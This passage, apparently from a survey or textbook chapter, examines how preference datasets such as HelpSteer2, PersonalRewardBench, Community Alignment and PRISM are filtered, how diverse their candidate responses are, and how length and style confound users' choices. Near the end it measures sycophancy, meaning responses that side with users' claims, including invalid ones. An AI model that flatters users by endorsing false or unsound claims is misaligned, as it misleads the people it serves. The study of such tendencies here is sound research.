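Filters can change a dataset's level of disagreement more directly. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built to train a single reward model for everyone. The researchers first removed prompts that weren't in English or contained code, because their American annotators weren't expected to know other languages or programming. At least three annotators then scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more people scored it, and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most. For example, if five people gave scores of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0, only the three 4s would remain.

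The company that supplied the annotators also removed work by people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped any pair in which the remaining helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, they and the company excluded about half of all annotations.

The reason for filtering was that inconsistent labels can confuse a reward model about what makes a response good. Filtering makes sense when the aim is one model for everyone, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement reflects personal preference. It becomes a problem if someone uses the remaining data to estimate how much people differ, because a person who consistently likes unusual answers could look like an unreliable annotator.

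In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later restored the annotations that the original release had left out. People disagreed about which response was better in 24% of the roughly 12,000 pairs, not counting cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to reasonable differences, such as how much detail people want, rather than to mistakes. Since the final filter removed only about a tenth of the pairs, at least half of the disputed pairs must have stayed in the original release. The release gave only combined scores for them, which hid the disagreement.

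### Selecting for disagreement

Ryan and colleagues wanted a difficult test of personalization, so they filtered in the other direction. They first kept only users with at least five preference pairs, because a method needs to learn from some of a user's choices and predict others.

They then asked GPT-4o-mini whether reasonable people could disagree about which response was better. Questions with one correct answer failed this test, as did requests to translate or reformat a text. GPT-4o-mini matched the researchers' hand labels 83% of the time, so about one decision in six may be wrong. All users' data passes through this same filter for what counts as a matter of taste.

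For the last filter, five language models judged each remaining pair, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all five agreed. They reasoned that a pair was too easy if all the models preferred the user's choice, and that if they all preferred the other response, the user had probably made a mistake or was trying to trick the system. This reasoning will often be right, since some responses in the source data were nonsense. But the filter would also remove choices that reflect a user's real taste when it differs from that of all five models, and a personalized model should help that user most.

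Disagreement between models is also an imperfect proxy for disagreement between people. Models may split over two nearly equal responses, where a user's choice reveals little about her taste. They may also agree when people wouldn't. For example, one of the removed prompts asks for films like the video game Factorio, and people's tastes in films vary.

This filter also affects comparisons between methods. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the five filtering judges and one of the models that Ryan and colleagues tested. Without user information, it scored 57% on the Chatbot Arena part and 54% on the PRISM part. These scores are low partly because the filter removed the pairs that were easy for all five judges, including Llama.

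### How the two kinds of filter bias the results

Another example, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. Ten users each judge the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 60 pairs, split 8–2 on 20 pairs, and split 5–5 on the other 20. Each user would always make the same choice if shown a pair again. The last column shows the accuracy of a model that predicts the majority's choice for everyone.

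| Data kept | Pairs | Chance that two users disagree | Accuracy of one model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 18% | 86% |
| 5–5 splits removed | 80 | 9% | 95% |
| Unanimous pairs removed | 40 | 46% | 65% |

The room for personalization is the gap between the best accuracy one model for everyone can reach and the limit set by users' own consistency. In this example, the limit is 100% and the users are the same in all three rows. The room is 14 points in the full data, 5 points after removing the even splits, and 35 points after removing the unanimous pairs.

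HelpSteer2's filters push the data towards the second row, and PersonalRewardBench's filters are meant to push it towards the third. A company that relied on data like HelpSteer2's could conclude that its customers all want the same thing. If it relied on data like PersonalRewardBench's, it could greatly overestimate how many of its everyday conversations personalization would improve. PersonalRewardBench can still be useful for comparing methods on hard cases.

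### Checks to run

**Topic overlap.** An auditor can group the prompts by topic, as Kirk and colleagues did, and count the users in each group. Shuffling the user identifiers many times and recounting gives a baseline. If the real topics contain far fewer users than the shuffled ones, the prompts carry information about the users who wrote them. In PRISM, 84% of the groups of near-identical prompts were at least as demographically mixed as expected for random groups of the same size.

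A more direct test is to train a classifier to guess which of two users wrote a prompt, then test it on unseen conversations. Accuracy near 50% means the prompts reveal little about who wrote them. The auditor should repeat the test within each language, since a prompt in Italian already suggests an Italian annotator. In Community Alignment, the auditor can also compare how well a model without user identifiers scores on the shared prompts and on the opening prompts that annotators wrote. A much higher score on the annotators' own prompts would suggest that the model is using what they reveal about the user, although those prompts might also be easier.

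**Share removed.** The auditor should count both pairs and users after every filter, because a filter can remove whole groups of people. These are the figures for PersonalRewardBench, with each percentage calculated from what the previous filter left:

| Filter | Chatbot Arena: pairs removed | Chatbot Arena: users left | PRISM: pairs removed | PRISM: users left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least five pairs per user | 69% | 1,004 of 13,383 | Unclear | 1,294 of 1,396 |
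| Reasonable people could disagree | 61% | 353 | 49% | 734 |
| The five judges don't all agree | 66% | 131 | 37% | 720 |

Only 4% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 1% of its users remain, so results on that part describe a small group of frequent visitors. The PRISM entry is unclear because Ryan and colleagues report 68,371 starting pairs, but Kirk and colleagues use that number for individual rated responses. Reading a random sample of the removed items also helps, especially those where the user disagreed with every judge.

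If several people rated the same items, the auditor can calculate how often two of them disagree before and after each filter. Wang and colleagues measured agreement about helpfulness with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after improvements to the process, and to 0.791 after the final filter. The first increase came from both clearer instructions and the removal of dissenting scores, so it doesn't show how much real disagreement the filtering removed. The auditor would need the original annotations to separate these effects.

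Where each prompt has only one rater, as in most of PRISM, an auditor can't measure disagreement this way. The best substitute is to take a model that has no user information and wasn't one of the filter's judges, and test it on the data before and after each filter. If its accuracy falls sharply, as from 86% to 65% in the example, the filter has made the data harder for any single model. The fall doesn't show whether the remaining pairs reflect personal taste or close calls. Builders can make this check possible by releasing a random sample of the unfiltered data with the benchmark.

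## Checking whether the candidate responses differ in content and values

Even with varied prompts and light filters, a dataset can offer its users four versions of the same answer. The fullest evidence on how often this happens comes from the research behind Community Alignment. Zhang and colleagues asked people which values they prefer in a chatbot's answers and measured which values 21 models express. They then tested whether a model can learn a preference for the values that are usually missing.

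### Two dimensions of values

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two dimensions from the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer questions on topics such as the importance of God in their lives, their national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, respect for authority and established customs, while secular-rational values put reason and individual choice first. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values emphasise economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values emphasise autonomy, tolerance, the environment and a say in public decisions.

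Zhang and colleagues first tested whether these dimensions matter for chatbots, in a pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants judged responses to everyday prompts and wrote their own. The pilot covered four dimensions, including individualism and views on gender roles, and people's preferences differed most on Inglehart and Welzel's two. Choosing the dimensions with the most disagreement makes sense for testing whether datasets miss something important, but it means the main survey can't show how much people differ on a typical feature of a response.

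### What people chose

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 prompts, which covered everyday uses such as travel recommendations, productivity tips and help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four short responses to each. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four responses. One was its default answer, and the researchers selected the other three by hand, one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's.

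Choosing a secular-rational response counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. On the other dimension, self-expression counted as 1 and survival as 0. Averaging a person's choices on each dimension gives two scores, which place that person at a point in a square.

In all five countries, the scores centred on the middle of the square, but a substantial share of people fell clearly within each quarter. The countries looked much alike, even though Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their prompts were everyday and unpolitical.

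The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave people two options at that end and only one at the other. People picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picks. Leaving it out therefore removes most of the American choices, which are evidence that many people like the answer models usually give. When Zhang and colleagues put the default back in, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant share of people in every country stayed on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension remained balanced.

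### What the models wrote

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, and sampled 20 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o compared each response with the balanced one from the survey and judged which was more secular-rational, or which was more self-expressive. On the survey's hand-labelled responses, it was right 80–84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension.

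In English, nearly every model scored in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. An auditor who finds little variety in a dataset's English responses therefore can't assume that its responses in other languages vary as little.

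Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses match only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate this, they took the lowest score that any model got on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% of people were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent people's choices were. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions. An American who picked the default 61% of the time would have five or six scored choices left, or about three per dimension. If everyone picked at random among the three curated responses, with three choices per dimension, 63% would average at least 0.5 on a given dimension and 40% would on both. So if the lowest model scores were about 0.5, the edge of the models' quarter, random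 picking alone would produce a figure close to 41%.

People surely didn't pick at random, but part of the spread in their scores must be noise. One could measure the noise by scoring each person on half of their prompts and checking how well that score predicts their score on the other half. The finding that models' responses cluster in one quarter doesn't depend on how large the noise is, because each model's score averages over all the prompts.

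### Why more randomness or more models may not help

Dataset builders usually get variety by sampling responses independently, either from one model at a high temperature or from several models. A language model gives every possible next token $i$ a number $z_i$ and picks one with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Raising $T$ gives unlikely tokens a better chance, which readily changes the wording. But there are many ways to word the same secular advice, so the values can stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature, they found no steady relationship between it and the range of values in the responses.

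They also counted how often a set of four responses, the usual maximum in preference collection, contained at least one of a given kind. Averaged across models, 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival response. If each response independently has probability $p$ of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $n = 4$, a result of 15% means $p$ is about 4%. A builder would then need 23 independent responses per prompt to reach 60%, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer.

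Using several models replaces $(1-p)^4$ with $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4)$, where $p_i$ is the probability for model $i$. If all four probabilities are small, the product is still close to 1. Adding models helps only if some of them tend to express different values, and in English none of the 21 clearly did.

### Writing the candidates together

Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which generating one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompted a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming specific ones. The model writes each response with the earlier ones in context, so it can make the new one different.

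One of their prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent answers from GPT-4o all opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested talking through the task, another recommended starting with five minutes of work, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity. Across the survey's prompts, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

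Negative correlation can't account for all of this increase. Suppose each kind of response stayed as common as before for every prompt, and the model only spread them more evenly across the sets. A kind that makes up a share $p$ of the responses can appear in at most $4p$ of the sets of four, or in all of them once $p$ reaches 25%. With independent sampling, it appears in $1-(1-p)^4$ of them. The relative gain is largest at $p = 25\%$, where perfect spreading raises the share of sets from 68% to 100%, a factor of 1.46. At most, that would raise traditional responses from 15% to 22% of sets and survival responses from 30% to 44%. The instruction must therefore also have made these responses more common overall.

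That is useful for finding out what people prefer, but it means the candidates don't represent what the model would normally write. An auditor shouldn't use choices from such sets to estimate how satisfied people are with the model's ordinary answers.

### What a model can learn from each kind of set

Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts to test whether the extra variety makes a difference in training. They made three datasets, using 5,463 opening prompts for training and 608 for testing. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four responses to each prompt independently of one another. The second kept PRISM's original responses from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote the four responses together.

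For each of the four target values, such as traditional values, a GPT-4o judge then chose the response in each set that best expressed that value. The judge compared every pair of responses in both orders and declared a tie if the two verdicts conflicted.

They tried four ways of adapting a model to these choices, each with a small and a large Llama model:

- Prompt steering puts ten of the chosen responses in the model's instructions as examples, without any training.
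- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the chosen responses.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write new responses and rewards it when the judge prefers them to one from the dataset.

Finally, the same judge compared each adapted model with its original version on the test prompts. A win rate of 50% means the model didn't move towards the target value. The table gives the range of win rates across the three training methods and both model sizes.

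| Target value | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, responses written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Most results rose from near chance to around 70–90%, but the secular-rational rates improved much less, probably because Llama's answers already lean that way and leave little room for change. The methods also learned survival values slightly better than chance from the 21 models' responses, so mixing models did add some contrast. Prompt steering gained the least. With the small Llama model and survival values, it reached 43% with jointly written responses and 49% with responses from the 21 models, the only one of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size in which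 joint writing did worse.

The cancellation argument predicts the low rates with independent responses. If all four responses are equally secular, the judge has no basis for choosing the most traditional one. The researchers broke such ties arbitrarily, so the model trains on labels that are partly noise.

The GRPO results are harder to compare because the training settings weren't always the same. GRPO includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and this penalty was often stronger for the independent responses. Without the stronger penalty, some models collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, but a stronger penalty also pushes the win rate towards 50%. The gap remained where the penalties were equal. For the small model and traditional values, GRPO reached 51% with one model's independent responses and 83% with jointly written ones.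 The SFT and DPO results don't have this problem and show the same pattern.

### What the judge and the two dimensions leave open

Zhang and colleagues use one judge for both the labels and the grades. They argue that their main result doesn't require the judge to be right about what counts as traditional. Even if the judge's criterion is slightly off, a model should be able to learn it from the judge's labels. With independent responses, the model mostly failed to learn it. This argument is a good defence of the negative result, but human graders would have to confirm the improvement.

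The choice of dimensions has a similar effect. If a model can't learn two of the broadest differences in human values from a dataset, the dataset has a serious gap, whatever else it contains. But success on those two doesn't show that joint writing captures other preferences, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their positive result. They point out that the jointly written answers often differ in ways that don't fit either dimension, as in the procrastination example.

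Candidates that differ in values can still be alike in other ways, such as style. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines Community Alignment for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It compares the chosen response with each of the three rejected ones in 3,144 English examples. In 67.8% of these pairs, both responses were equally agreeable, so we can't tell from the choice whether the annotator likes agreement. The chosen response was more agreeable in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%. Annotators as a group therefore had almost no preference for agreement, but some may like it and others dislike it.

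### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Instead of looking for particular values, researchers often measure how similar responses are overall. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, as in the grouping of PRISM's prompts by topic. The cosine similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

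*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot users, with 50 responses per prompt from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver.

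A similarity of 0.8 can only be judged high or low against a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, but such pairs usually answer different prompts, so one response might be about a new religion and the other about oxygen in the air. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score above this baseline, because they share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary, whether or not they make the same point. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the random pairs are only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

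The figure lacks a proper null, meaning the values that a measure takes when the effect is absent. Schaeffer and colleagues built one from pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each response's main idea. Both methods used responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

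| Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues report | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to labels | 54% | 20% |

The figures for all pairs come from min-p sampling, a setting meant to increase variety. The similarity is at least as high with ordinary sampling.

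Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold, so a score above it doesn't prove that two responses say the same thing. But pairs in general pass it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

This null also has a weakness, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. All its responses come from models, so any style the models share raises the similarity between different ideas and makes the remaining effect look smaller.

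A null based on different ideas also can't measure how often the ideas differ, which matters most for a candidate set. Schaeffer and colleagues' labels do give this frequency for the time metaphors. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 mostly newer models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. Only 3.3% of the latter responses used weaving. They conclude that there is one dominant idea with many rare ones, not two clusters. That is still very concentrated for a preference dataset, since four random responses from the newer models would all contain a river about 42% of the time.

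Other prompts produce more variety. Time was among the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. For metaphors about nature, the most common idea accounted for only 23% of responses. An average over many prompts can therefore hide the fact that some produce plenty of contrast and others almost none.

### Comparing models with people

The river is also an old and common metaphor among people, so a fair test has to include human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used an existing collection of volunteers' answers and compared them with the responses of 23 openly available models to 390 prompts in 13 languages.

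The average similarity was 0.857 between two responses from the same model, 0.750 between two from different models, and 0.657 between two from different people. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. Most of the models' similarity therefore seems to come from answering the same prompt, but models were still more alike than people in every language except Basque.

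The human baseline also has limits. It had only about three answers per prompt, and the models' responses were roughly four times as long. When Davey and colleagues cut all responses to 500 characters, the gap between a single model and different people barely changed. They didn't repeat this check for the gap between different models and different people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites further support from Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after controlling for response structure.

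Even with a human baseline, overall similarity isn't the same as similarity in content. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares human and machine answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The machine answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 for the human ones. The models typically mentioned four themes per answer, compared with one for humans, but covered them in similar ways.

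Rewording a prompt can raise some of these measures much more than others. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, such as asking for an original metaphor without clichés. All five made the embeddings more diverse. The most effective, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain. Jiang and colleagues had argued that developers need to change how they train models because min-p sampling failed. These results show that prompting can increase measured diversity without retraining, but it remains unclear from them whether prompting produces many more ideas. The evidence for Zhang and colleagues' instruction is stronger on this point because they counted the values in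 each set directly.

### Measuring contrast in a dataset

An audit is better started with a feature on which users could plausibly differ, such as religious content, than with a general similarity score. The auditor labels that feature in every candidate without looking at which one the user chose, and checks a sample of the labels by hand. The auditor then reports the share of candidate sets in which the feature varies between responses. The share of all responses that have the feature can be misleading. For example, if half the sets are entirely religious and half entirely secular, 50% of responses are religious, but no user ever had a choice between the two.

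The auditor should then work out how many useful comparisons this leaves per user. If 4% of responses are traditional, as in the calculation above, and the two responses in each pair are independent, about 8% of pairs ($2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96$) will contain exactly one traditional response. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. One or two of the 19, or about five of the 67, would involve a choice about traditional values, so even a large dataset can contain too little evidence about any one person.

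An auditor who also wants to report overall similarity needs reference scores from the same prompts. Reworded copies of a single answer show how high the score goes when only the wording differs. Answers deliberately written from opposite positions show how low it goes when the values differ, and answers written by several people show how much variety to expect without a model. If the rewordings and the opposing answers score about the same, the measure can't detect differences in values, so a high score isn't evidence that the dataset lacks them.

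## Checking length, format and tone

Two responses can express opposite values and still have the same length, layout and tone. Dataset builders often arrange this because style affects which response people choose, and the builders usually want to learn about something other than style.

### PRISM's 50-word limit

Kirk and colleagues had good reasons to ask PRISM's models for answers of about 50 words. If one answer is three times as long as another, a participant may pick it for its views or just for its detail. Participants also had to read up to four responses after every opening prompt, and even with short answers the whole task took 70 minutes on average.

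The models followed the instruction loosely. A quarter of the responses had 46 words or fewer, and a quarter had 128 or more. Participants could therefore show some preference for length, and longer answers scored higher on average. Kirk and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores of about 30,000 opening responses and found that each extra 100 characters was associated with 2.7 more points on the 100-point scale. At about six characters per word, including the space, going from 46 words to 128 would correspond to about 13 more points.

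That may not be an effect of length, though, because the regression doesn't control for which model wrote the response. If weak models gave the shortest answers, those answers may have scored low because they were worse, not because they were short. The effect of lists is also hard to interpret. A list raised the score by 7.2 points, but line breaks lowered it by 10.8. Since a list needs line breaks, a response with a list scored about 3.6 points lower than a single paragraph of the same length. All the features in the regression together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

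The length limit makes it hardest to learn the preferences of people who want long answers. The hard caps of 200 or 256 tokens leave room for roughly 150 to 190 words, though at least one response, at 742 words, exceeded them. A participant who wanted a 500-word explanation under several headings almost never had one to choose. She might pick a 128-word response over a 46-word one, but so would someone who thinks 128 words is ideal and would hate 500, so we couldn't tell them apart by their choices.

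### Removing a confounder can remove a preference

In the weighted-sum model, giving both responses the same length makes a user's content weight easier to estimate but her length weight impossible to estimate. This matters little to researchers who study which values people prefer, but the length weight may be one of the first things to learn for a company that wants its assistant to adapt to each customer.

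A builder can keep both weights by varying length independently of content, so that long answers are no more likely to be religious than short ones. This requires extra comparisons, and the number depends on how much users care about length. For example, a user with a content weight of 1 picks her preferred content 73% of the time when lengths are equal. If lengths differ in every pair by an amount that matters as much to her as the content, an analyst needs about a third more comparisons than with equal lengths to estimate her content weight equally well. If the length difference matters three times as much as the content, her choices mostly follow length and the analyst needs about 6.5 times as many comparisons as with equal lengths.

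The median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, so a limit is easier to defend there than in a dataset with hundreds of comparisons per person. But a limit is a poor default for a dataset meant to show how users differ in general.

### How often people disagree about style

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues restored the individual annotations in HelpSteer2 and also obtained them for a second dataset, MultiPref. Four annotators compared each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs of responses. They chose the better response or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has a separate score for each response, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

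Among pairs where at least one annotator had a significant preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 random disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with one or more causes per pair, to see whether they could apply the list consistently. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that here counted overlapping sets as partial agreement, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The labels are therefore usable, but applying them still takes a lot of judgement.

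| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity: how much detail or explanation | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format: paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
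| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists six factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. PRISM's length caps would have ruled out the first response, so this disagreement would not have arisen.

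The average can hide such differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research found annotators' combined choices favour long responses, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A builder who sees only the combined bias may try to remove the effect of length, even though much of that effect reflects personal taste.

The percentages are rough because the samples were small. With 50 pairs, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The researchers also inferred the causes by reading the responses, and length is an obvious explanation for disagreement when two responses differ greatly in length. One check would be to count how often responses differ this much in length when annotators agree. If they do so about as often, length might explain little of the disagreement.

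The prompts affect the figures too. Safety refusals appear in MultiPref's sample but not in HelpSteer2's. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so this difference may come from the prompts rather than the annotators.

### Why a reward model still picks a clear winner

A reward model meant for everyone should be less certain about pairs that people disagree on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained some on the majority's choice, as is usual. This treats a 3–1 split among four annotators the same as a 4–0 vote, and training pushes the two responses' scores apart in both cases. They trained others on every annotator's vote. The best prediction for a 3–1 split is then a 75% preference for the majority's choice, so these models could in principle learn to be less certain about such pairs.

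The table shows the average probability that each model gave to its own preferred response, on pairs it hadn't seen in training.

| Training labels | MultiPref: people agree | MultiPref: people diverge | HelpSteer2: people agree | HelpSteer2: people diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice | 79% | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Every vote | 67% | 66% | 72% | 68% |

Training on every vote made the models less confident overall, but barely more so on divisive pairs. This is probably because a new pair comes with no votes, so the model has to rely on features such as length. If most people like detail and a large minority doesn't, the model still scores the detailed answer higher, and a single score per response can't show that a minority disagrees. A language model acting as a judge had the same problem. It named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divisive pairs and 73% of the pairs where people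 agreed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained a model that gives each response an average score and a variance, where a high variance means people are likely to disagree about the response. They tested whether it could distinguish sharply divided pairs from the rest, using a measure on which chance is 0.5. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, a modest improvement over the ordinary models, which scored between 0.44 and 0.49. It was no less accurate at predicting choices. Even a perfect version would only show where users differ, and a developer would still need user identifiers to learn which users want the short answer.

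### Other ways of fixing style

Community Alignment limits differences in style by using Llama to write every response. Annotators can therefore compare values without also comparing different companies' writing habits, but they can't express a preference for another model's style. Some differences in style remain because Llama was told to be brief only when writing the default response. An analyst can use these differences to study length, as long as they don't coincide with differences in values.

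For PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues relied on their choice of eight top models to keep the responses similar in length, and they describe no length filter. An auditor should therefore measure whether the lengths are similar.

Their analysis suggests that some variation remained. They simulated 1,000 users and fitted a regression for each one to predict which responses the user liked most and least, based on features of the text. The users didn't all lean the same way on length or on formatting such as bullet points. If the responses had all been equally long, the regressions couldn't have found any preference about length.

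The users did tend to share a dislike of very formal responses. This could come from the ten reward models that make up every user. If $w_b$ is the weight on reward model $b$, a user's preference between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b\,\big[RM_b(x,y_1) - RM_b(x,y_2)\big]$$

Zollo and colleagues drew the weights for the ten reward models from a distribution with no negative values, so if all ten models score the informal response higher, every possible user prefers it. PersonalLLM can test whether a method learns different tastes for length, but it can't represent a user who likes formal prose more than any of the ten models do.

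Jang and colleagues set the three style differences in P-SOUPS in advance, so they know what each simulated user wants and can check exactly whether a model provides it. The dataset can't show whether real people care about these differences, or about others, such as the use of lists and headings. It also has no user who wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions.

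### Agreement with the user

Tone includes how far a response sides with the user. Li, Zhou and colleagues found in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* that people favour responses that support their own stances. This would be a shared taste if everyone had it to the same degree. Otherwise, it could in principle be personalized.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* measures this in Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses usually come from different models. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model then rated each response on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it.

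The first four columns come from the study. The last column is calculated from them and leaves out pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Chosen response less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) | Chosen response more agreeable, if the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 59% |
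| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 52% |

The gap depends on both how often the responses differ and how people choose when they do. If $D$ is the share of pairs that differ and $p$ is the figure in the last column, the gap is $D(2p-1)$. When the responses differed, HH-RLHF's annotators and Chatbot Arena's users both picked the more agreeable one 59% of the time. HH-RLHF has the larger gap only because its responses differed more often, so the gap doesn't show that its annotators like agreement more.

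Community Alignment's gap is small because its responses differed in only 30% of pairs, and annotators had almost no overall preference in those pairs. Even with as many differing pairs as HH-RLHF, its gap would be only about 3 points.

Agreeing with a claim can be appropriate if the claim is valid, so the researchers also labelled each claim's validity. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. The datasets differed most on invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers suggest that Chatbot Arena's visitors pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may be thinking more about values. That's plausible, but the prompts and responses also differ between the datasets, so the comparison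 can't isolate the effect of the annotators.

To check their grader, the researchers had three people judge whether responses in 299 examples agreed inappropriately, then compared the majority verdict with the grader's. The two matched in 92% of cases, and in every mismatch the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not. This supports the grader's yes-or-no judgements more than its scores on the seven-step scale, where it often confused neighbouring steps. Two responses on the same step can also differ in warmth, so "equal" means only that they received the same score on this scale.

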